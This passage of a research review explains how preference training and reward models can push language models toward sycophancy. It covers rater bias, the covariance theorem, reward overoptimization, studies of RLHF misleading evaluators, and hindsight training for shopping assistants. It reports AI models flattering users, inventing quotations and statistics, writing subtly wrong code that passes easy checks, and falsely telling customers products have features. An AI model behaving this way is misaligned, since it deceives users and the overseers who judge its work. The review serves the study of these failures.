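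- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right";
- a paragraph explaining why the user was wrong;
- a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the user, which a reward model had picked from 4,096 attempts.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of a preference for flattery, because the agreeing paragraph was a developed argument and the bare correction was a single sentence. The explained correction is a fairer comparison. The reward model usually scored it above the agreeing paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing paragraph scored higher 45% of the time.

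Sharma and colleagues then had five crowdworkers compare the explained correction with the agreeing paragraph in each pair, and told them not to look anything up. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A persuasive argument that they couldn't check, or their own belief in the misconception, would explain their mistakes better than flattery does, since they were not the users in these conversations. Some of their choices may not have been mistakes. The hardest group included the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that there is an epidemic of sleep loss, which a well-informed person might defend, and the researchers warn that some of the 266 statements may be true.

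To find out whether the Claude 2 reward model would push a language model towards sycophancy, the researchers measured three behaviours:

- feedback sycophancy: praising a text more when the user says they like it;
- answer sycophancy: answering less accurately when the user suggests a wrong answer;
- mimicry sycophancy: going along with the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

All three appeared to some degree in the five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, a user's wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user said they were very unsure.

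The reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues first tried best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, this reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model, during the training of Claude 2, increased feedback sycophancy and mimicry. With a different reward model, it increased feedback and answer sycophancy and had no clear effect on mimicry. The Claude model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed too.

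Even where best-of-N reduced sycophancy, it could have reduced it further. The reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers began each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers. In a harder test, they told a model to argue for the misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers for each and used the reward model to select one. For the hardest group of misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% if the reward model had selected a truthful answer whenever there was one. It therefore passed over an available truthful answer for about half of these misconceptions. Raters can't be solely responsible for this, because Anthropic had trained the reward model partly on judgements by AI systems.

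*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. Participants rated a sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and they had more trust in the sycophantic model's ability and integrity. Training on these ratings would reward sycophantic replies.

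But more flattery does not always bring higher ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. They generally rated the mildly affirming replies warmest, and in most conditions warmth ratings fell once the replies became openly sycophantic. Participants could also tell the levels of sycophancy apart, and saw a particularly large jump between the affirming replies and the next level up.

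*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar limit. Participants discussed topics with an ordinary assistant, an "objective" one, or one of two sycophantic ones. The ordinary assistant got the highest average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one got 3.76 and 3.73. Participants also thought the objective assistant was less respectful than the others. They seem to have disliked the objective manner more than they enjoyed flattery.

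Raters would probably not penalize the tapering schedule for flattery. It contains one sentence of congratulation and then practical advice, so a rater would have to know that the advice is wrong to see the response as sycophantic. The correction, however, openly contradicts the user.

### Votes without a settled preference

Some raters may vote without having a preference. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that many people answer political questions on which they have no opinion, and answer them differently a few months later. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. One PRISM rater three times saw a model reply to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100.

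The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to raters having no real preference. In another 14, they thought raters had formed a preference on the spot and weighed different things each time. One rater gave 87 points, then 54, to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the raters for their reasons.

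Random votes can't explain a preference for flattery, because they favor neither answer. Suppose that 20% of the doctors' votes in the worked example were coin tosses. The wrong answer would then win 18% of comparisons (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%) instead of 10%. Even if every vote were a coin toss, it would win only half. Preferences that raters form on the spot can do more damage, because they may consistently follow whatever stands out, such as a confident tone or a friendly opening.

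In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a model were. One rater gave 100 points to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

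The filtered verdicts are not necessarily correct. A rater who scores every request close to 100 will look very consistent because the scores have little room to vary, so the filter may favour severe raters over thoughtful ones. Removing raters also changes some close majorities by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would lead to better reward models. They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

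### Tired and distressed raters

The same person may also judge differently after hours of reading about abuse and self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, and that models learn this preference from them. They present this as a hypothesis and collected no data from raters. Most of the evidence they cite for the strain comes from content moderation, where workers have reported disturbing material, high quotas and little support. Much less public evidence exists about the people who compare chatbot answers.

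Their calculations show how such an effect could survive in a large dataset. Let f be the share of judgements that raters make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the chance of choosing the supportive answer:

```
observed preference = preference without strain + f × δ
```

In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so a preference of 50% becomes 53% and the supportive answer gains about 0.12 points in the reward model. Adding raters won't remove the shift if the new ones work under the same conditions. Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than it looks. In another of their examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group, and provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. They chose all of these values for illustration, and nobody has measured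 the real ones.

They also list five predictions. The first is that raters' preference for unconditional support should grow with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Another is that the effect on models should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness, and close to zero on neutral questions. Their planned pilot study would give 200 prompts to three versions of one public model, taken from successive stages of its training. It would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable and can detect differences between kinds of prompt. Even a positive result wouldn't link those differences to the raters' state, because each stage of training also added new data.

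Testing the first prediction would require companies' records of what each rater saw and chose over time. Even with those records, a change in raters' choices could come from the material instead of stress, because raters who see more distressing prompts also judge different answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled experiments that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. If raters in both conditions judged the same pairs of answers, a difference in their choices would be much easier to attribute to stress.

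## How does training enlarge a small bias in the ratings?

Tuning can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong habit, because a model earns the most reward by giving the higher-scoring answer every time, even if raters preferred it only slightly more often. The hurried lay raters in the last worked example preferred the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but a model tuned on their ratings could learn to agree much more often than that.

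In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. Suppose that before tuning, the model agrees with the blood-pressure patient 30% of the time and corrects the mistake the other 70%, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons.

### Reweighting the answers

RLHF looks for the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for straying from the starting model. The best possible solution has a simple form:

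```
new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z
```

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. β is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes answers towards high reward. (It is the reciprocal of the penalty weight that had the same letter earlier, so InstructGPT's weight of 0.02 would be a β of 50 here.)

A 60% preference corresponds to a lead of ln(60/40), or 0.405 points. If corrections score 0, their weight is always 1, while the weight of agreeing answers is exp(0.405 × β), which is the same as 1.5 to the power of β. At a β of 1:

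```
agreeing:    0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45
correcting:  0.7 × 1   = 0.70
new share of agreeing answers = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.70) = 39%
```

At a β of 5, agreeing answers have a weight of 7.6 and a share of 76%. At a β of 10, their share rises to 96%, although the raters' preference is still 60%.

At InstructGPT's setting, the penalty is again too small to prevent this. Going from 30% agreement to 100% adds 0.28 points to the reward and only about 0.02 to the penalty. The formula describes the best solution, which training moves toward, but a real training run may stop well short of it.

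Shapira and colleagues' first theorem applies to any trait an answer can have, such as agreement, length or accuracy. Tuning changes the share of answers with the trait by the covariance between the trait and the weight exp(β × reward), divided by Z. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait have higher weights on average. For the patient, with β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1), or 0.105. Dividing by Z, which is 1.15, gives the rise of nine percentage points. Good traits spread the same way, so tuning would make answers more accurate if raters reliably favoured accuracy.

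Because of the factor 0.3 × 0.7, the effect nearly vanishes for a starting model that almost never agrees with a false belief, as Shapira and colleagues point out. Strong optimisation can still produce a large increase. A model that began with 1% agreement would reach only 1.5% at a β of 1, but 7% at a β of 5 and 37% at a β of 10.

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so a trait spreads if answers that have it earn more reward on average than answers that don't. With strong optimisation, the average reward can be a poor guide to which traits spread, because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. If 30% of answers agree at first, that share rises to 37% at a β of 1 but drops to 13% at a β of 2, because the few excellent corrections get so much weight.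 The opposite can also happen, with a few very persuasive agreeing answers making agreement more common even though corrections score higher on average.

### When a majority is not enough

The difference in average reward has to come from comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correction, since a choice between two agreeing answers only ranks those two against each other. It might seem to follow that agreement scores higher whenever raters usually prefer it. This is true if all agreeing answers are equally popular, but a few very unpopular ones can reverse it. Bradley-Terry scores are based on the logarithm of the odds, so a heavy defeat counts for much more than a narrow win:

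| Kind of agreeing answer | Share of agreeing answers | Wins against a correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a plausible schedule | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Says to stop all tablets today | 10% | 1% | −4.60 |

Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of these comparisons, but its average score is −0.09, slightly below the corrections' score of 0. Shapira and colleagues prove that an answer can have the lower average score no matter how large a majority prefers it.

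The exception hardly matters in this example, because agreement falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and only while β is below about 0.1. Stronger optimisation removes the reckless answers and favours the plausible ones, so agreement reaches 75% at β = 5.

A second exception arises when the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices badly. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which the average log-odds favour agreement but the fitted scores favour correction.

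### Adding expert labels

Suppose experts now supply some of the comparisons, and prefer the agreeing answer only 10% of the time, like the doctors in the earlier example. If they provide a tenth of the labels, the pooled preference for agreement is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 55%. The same formula then gives these rates of agreement after tuning:

| Share of labels from experts | Pooled preference for agreement | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
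|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 10% | 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |

When experts supply a tenth of the labels, the model agrees much less often at a β of 5 than it would without them, but still far more often than it did before tuning. When they supply a fifth, their preferences and those of the lay raters cancel out, and tuning leaves agreement at 30%. With a larger share of expert labels, stronger optimisation helps because it enlarges a preference for correction.

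The break-even share depends on how biased the lay raters are. With the 73% vote from the first example, experts would have to supply about 37% of the labels.

These figures are illustrative. They assume that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, and that developers pool the labels at random, so that experts and lay raters judge the same mix of questions. Developers could use a smaller share of expert labels if they sent experts the questions that lay raters most often get wrong. But even a thousand expert labels on tax questions would do little to improve answers about blood pressure.

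### Tests on reward models

Best-of-N sampling can enlarge the same bias without changing the model at all, because it selects from the top of the reward distribution. In Shapira and colleagues' version of the theorem for this method, the weight depends on an answer's rank among the model's possible answers:

```
change in trait = N × covariance(trait, U^(N − 1))
```

U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If we draw two answers at a time from the model in the example, 42% of the pairs contain one answer that agrees and one that doesn't. If the agreeing answer scores higher in 60% of those pairs, choosing the higher-scoring answer each time raises agreement from 30% to 34%.

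The result is more extreme if every agreeing answer scores above every correction. Best-of-N then returns an agreeing answer whenever it draws at least one, which happens 51% of the time with two draws, 76% with four and 94% with eight. Only the order of the scores matters, so the result is the same whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred agreement. Real scores overlap, so actual increases should be smaller.

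Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice, using questions from the sycophancy tests of Sharma and colleagues. In one question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it. The researchers scored the answers using public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

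On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer instead of suggesting one. On the other 60–70%, the corrections scored higher, so training a model to maximise the reward models' scores should reduce sycophancy on those questions.

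The 30–40% figure is based on answers that Shapira and colleagues instructed the language model to write in one of two ways. It had either to support the user and never admit that the user could be wrong, or to put factual accuracy first. The researchers did not control for length or tone, so the reward models may have scored the supportive answers higher for their encouraging style. Some questions are also odd tests of sycophancy, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

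The best-of-N test used more natural answers, drawn from a different model without telling it to agree or correct. The researchers first divided the questions by whether the reward model had scored agreement or correction higher. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Its measured preference therefore carried over to answers written without those instructions. Because the same reward model both sorted the questions and selected the answers, the test does not show whether another reward model would behave similarly.

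They also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. This comparison covers only one model and does not isolate the effect of biased ratings.

Preference data seem to vary from question to question in much the same way. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including Anthropic's and the votes from Chatbot Arena. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data could learn to agree with users only when they are right, provided that it can tell whether they are.

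Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt. The researchers did not test this.

### Penalising agreement

If agreement earns too much reward, developers can subtract some. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops tuning from making the model more sycophantic:

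```
corrected reward = reward − λ × A
```

A is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is ln(m1/m0)/β, or zero if that is negative, where m1 is the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers and m0 is the same average among corrections. In the blood-pressure example, λ is 0.405, exactly the lead that the raters gave to agreement. Among all tuned models that meet the condition, the corrected one is the closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

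The penalty leaves agreement at its starting rate of 30%. A developer would need a larger penalty or better labels to lower that rate. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief.

Computing A is harder. A detector has to recognise when an answer endorses the user's belief, which the answer may do only through what it mentions. The detector also has to determine whether that belief is false, and the lay raters lacked the knowledge to do this for the blood-pressure tablets. Without that knowledge, the penalty would push the model to contradict users who are right. Tuning against an imperfect detector can also teach the model to write answers that the detector misses.

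Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this kind. They detected sycophancy with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the reward model's internal activity as it processes an answer. They trained the probe on about 400 examples. Training only on questions of opinion would have taught it to treat all agreement as sycophancy, so they added cases in which the user was right and labelled agreement in those cases as acceptable. The probe correctly classified 94% of the examples held back for testing.

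They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying either "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. A model that ignored the user's opinion would be equally positive in both cases. When best-of-N used UltraRM, a public reward model trained partly on human preferences, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as N rose to 32. Subtracting the probe's penalty from the reward reversed this trend.

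A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest Starling-RM may not have learned the bias because its training preferences came entirely from AI systems, or because it was too small. They are unsure about the first explanation, since the AI system that supplied the preferences was somewhat sycophantic.

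The experiment shows that a penalty can work, at least for praise of poems, but not that one would make medical answers more accurate. One of the probe's training sets closely resembled the test, and the researchers left it to later work to check whether the penalty made answers worse in other ways. They also warn that such probes can be brittle.

### When the reward model misjudges its raters

Reward models also make their own errors in predicting what raters would choose, and tuning pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

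Human labels would have cost too much for an experiment of that size, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

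```
best-of-N:               gold score = d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning:  gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)
```

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

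The gold model was trained on the preferences of OpenAI's contractors. If they preferred the tapering schedule, the gold model would probably score it higher too, and a shift towards that answer would count as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want. Shapira and colleagues instead leave out the reward model's errors, by assuming unlimited data and ideal training. A real system can have both problems.

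Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on written criteria for medical answers reached its best score on a separate medical test, 31.2%, after about 240 training steps. Its score on that test then fell, while its score on the training criteria kept improving.

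True quality does not always fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-N would do no harm. It also cites an analysis of best-of-N and similar methods in which true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to quality.

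Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If the number of comparisons is the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 would increase the improvement by only about 12%. They used a gold reward model in place of raters, so even this gain is only in rated quality.

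### Which stage of training adds the sycophancy?

If biased preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when preference training begins. The evidence on whether it does conflicts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. The largest increases generally came from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On one measure, that stage added 8.0 percentage points to OLMo 3's sycophancy, preference training added 2.2, and a final stage that used automatic checks added 11.7. In the other two families, preference training made models less likely to adopt a wrong answer to suit the user.

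How sycophantic models are before fine-tuning is also uncertain. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, and a later check that did not find it in OpenAI's models of this kind.

Preference training can make a model more or less sycophantic, as the covariance theorem allows. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model with the same base model that differed only in their later training. The newer version was sycophantic about a tenth as often as the older one. In another pair, direct preference optimisation made a model 3.6 times as sycophantic.

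*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 more than doubled during preference training and then stayed level. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2.2 points above, because a low rate can double without rising by many points, and the two studies may have measured different behaviour.

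The researchers also trained 15 models on pairs in which one language model wrote the chosen answers and another wrote the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was compared with the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even though the pairs were not about agreeing with users. Better human raters could not have prevented this increase, because the choice depended on which model had written the answer.

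## Does training on ratings make models more convincing without making them more correct?

Under the formulas in the last section, a model can gain more approval without getting better at its task. To test whether this happens, researchers need people to judge answers the model gave before and after training to questions with known right answers. Wen and colleagues did this for reading comprehension and programming, using about 150 hours of human evaluation.

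### Two tasks and three training signals

In the reading task, each question about a long passage had two possible answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

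Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three signals:

- for reading, a general reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena;
- for reading, a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, which an earlier study had collected without a time limit;
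- for programming, a rule that gave 1 point to any program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to all others.

The rule stood in for human raters because there were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 tests of their own, all with simple inputs. Their verdicts correlated with the rule's at 0.59, almost as closely as with each other's (0.63), but with actual correctness at only 0.49.

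The evaluators were probably more careful than most crowdworkers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial of ten arguments each, they kept 35 and dropped those who did very badly, particularly people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept ten after removing cheats and careless testers. Evaluators in the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In programming, payments ranged from $1 to $9.

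Evaluators could consult the passage or run the program on their own tests, but they had only three minutes per reading question and ten per program. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at normal speed, so they could only skim it. The reading questions needed no specialist knowledge, and the programmers had some training in their subject. The study is therefore about limited time and information at least as much as limited expertise.

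### Approval before and after

Evaluators stated how confident they were that an answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They judged 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had answered:

| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
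| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rate here is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

In programming, the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount. Approving more correct programs would have lowered the error rate, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. In the reading task with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

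Error rates rose for 76% of evaluators with the general reward model, 71% with the task-specific one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Evaluators didn't make less effort either. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

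Wen and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that rewarded true correctness, and had people judge 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only a little or fell. The false positive rate went up much less than before. The increase in convincing errors therefore seems to come from what the training rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

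### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. After training, the model argued consistently for one answer, and its logical errors were harder to spot.

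In programming, training removed the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked up the banknotes of the previous two customers even for people at the front of the queue, an error evaluators easily spotted. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious error and passed all five tests that evaluators wrote for it.

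The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first one the evaluator wrote, so the worse program looked better. This is about what we should expect, since the training rewarded passing easy tests and the evaluators mostly wrote easy tests.

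A probe of the model's internal activity did little better than guessing at detecting flawed programs in this study. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, wanted to build on the study and reran its code for the reading task with the general reward model. They noticed that their trained models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B. The model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time before reinforcement learning.

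They traced this to the training code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as insufficient. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

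In most cases, then, the language model could only guess the answer and argue persuasively for its guess. This fits its accuracy, which was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, on questions where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues gave the whole story to both the language model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They told the reward model not to trust quotations that did not match the story. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened or withheld the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

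This is strong evidence that the missing text kept the original model from improving. It is weaker evidence about whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and people might find those wrong answers more convincing than the ones it gave before training. Even so, training could reduce the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved. If evaluators accepted 70.2% of the remaining errors, as they did in the original study, that share would be about 20%. Before training, when 51% of answers were wrong, it would be about 24% at the original study's starting acceptance rate of 46.7%.

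The GPT-4o figures may also understate how useful the shortened passages were. GPT-4o assessed whether a passage settled the question unambiguously, but part of a story can make one answer more likely without settling it. Training on true correctness raised accuracy in the original study, so if that version used the same shortened passages, the model could learn something from them.

The faults in the programming task were milder. The setup cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

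### The original authors' reply

In a reply included in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues deny that leaving the story out of the reward model's input was a mistake. They argue that they wanted to imitate flawed supervision, and that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. The training did not instruct the model to deceive people or directly reward it for doing so. They defend the shortened passages by saying that common training software also truncates text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents even if the largest ones can.

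The argument about limited time has some merit. Before training, the evaluators judged answers to reading questions correctly only 57–59% of the time, even with the passage in front of them. Having three minutes with a long text was not much better than having no text at all. A lay rater judging the tapering schedule for blood-pressure tablets is in a similar position.

Unlike the reward model, the evaluators could see the story. Training had shaped the arguments to score well with the reward model, but the arguments also misled evaluators, even though people with the passage might have caught the invented quotations.

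But raters' limited time doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. Only the point about cost could explain that, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try hard to avoid doing it. The original paper also presented its training as a standard method. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward models' inputs, but also from the language model's, so readers could easily take the omission for shorthand. A commenter on the forum version objects that later papers have cited the study as a natural example of misbehaviour rather than as a demonstration with deliberately flawed supervision.

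The reading results are therefore best taken as evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor its judge can tell which answer is right. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is more reliable, although its reward was a hand-written rule and only ten people judged the programs. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

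### When the model has the right information

In another set of experiments, the model had the facts it needed to answer correctly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants based on Llama models. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The assistant could see a table of each product's features (with a few entries marked as unknown), while the customer had to ask about them.

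They trained one version on satisfaction straight after the conversation. For the other, the judge first learned something about how the purchase had turned out, and only then gave its feedback. A larger language model played the customer and supplied all the training judgements. To measure whether the advice had been any good, Liang and colleagues gave each purchase a score:

```
bought nothing:                   0
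bought an unsuitable product:    −1
bought a suitable product:       lowest price of a suitable product / price paid
```

A customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable product cost $500 would score 0.5. In the simulations, training on immediate satisfaction raised the customers' ratings while this score fell, eventually below zero. The researchers then had 200 people use the finished assistants:

| | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained with hindsight |
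|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant, even though its customers made much better purchases. Customers with more expertise would not have solved the problem, because even an electronics engineer can't judge a feature that only the assistant can see.

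The human study compares two trained models and does not include the model from before training. For that comparison, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, varied what the assistant knew about the feature that the customer wanted, always for the cheapest product. Another language model classified the assistant's claims. The table shows how often the assistant said that the product had the feature:

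| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training on immediate satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant usually avoided the false claim before training but made it two-thirds of the time afterwards, so missing information can't explain the change. The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Its claims had drifted away from those beliefs, so it had not simply become confused about the facts.

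The objection that the model could not have known the answer does not apply to these results, but the judge still could not check the answer at the time. Real customers can read a product page, and real raters can sometimes search the web. The change was also much smaller outside the shop. On a general set of tests, the average score for avoiding invented facts fell from 0.44 to 0.43, and the sycophancy measure rose from 0.685 to 0.700.

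### Training for persuasion

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded two small open models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. On one set of tests, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained with a stubborn listener used more false information than those trained with a neutral one.

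*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model meant to change their minds. In one method, a reward model trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations predicted how far each possible reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn, the reply with the highest prediction was chosen from at least 12 candidates, a technique called best-of-N.

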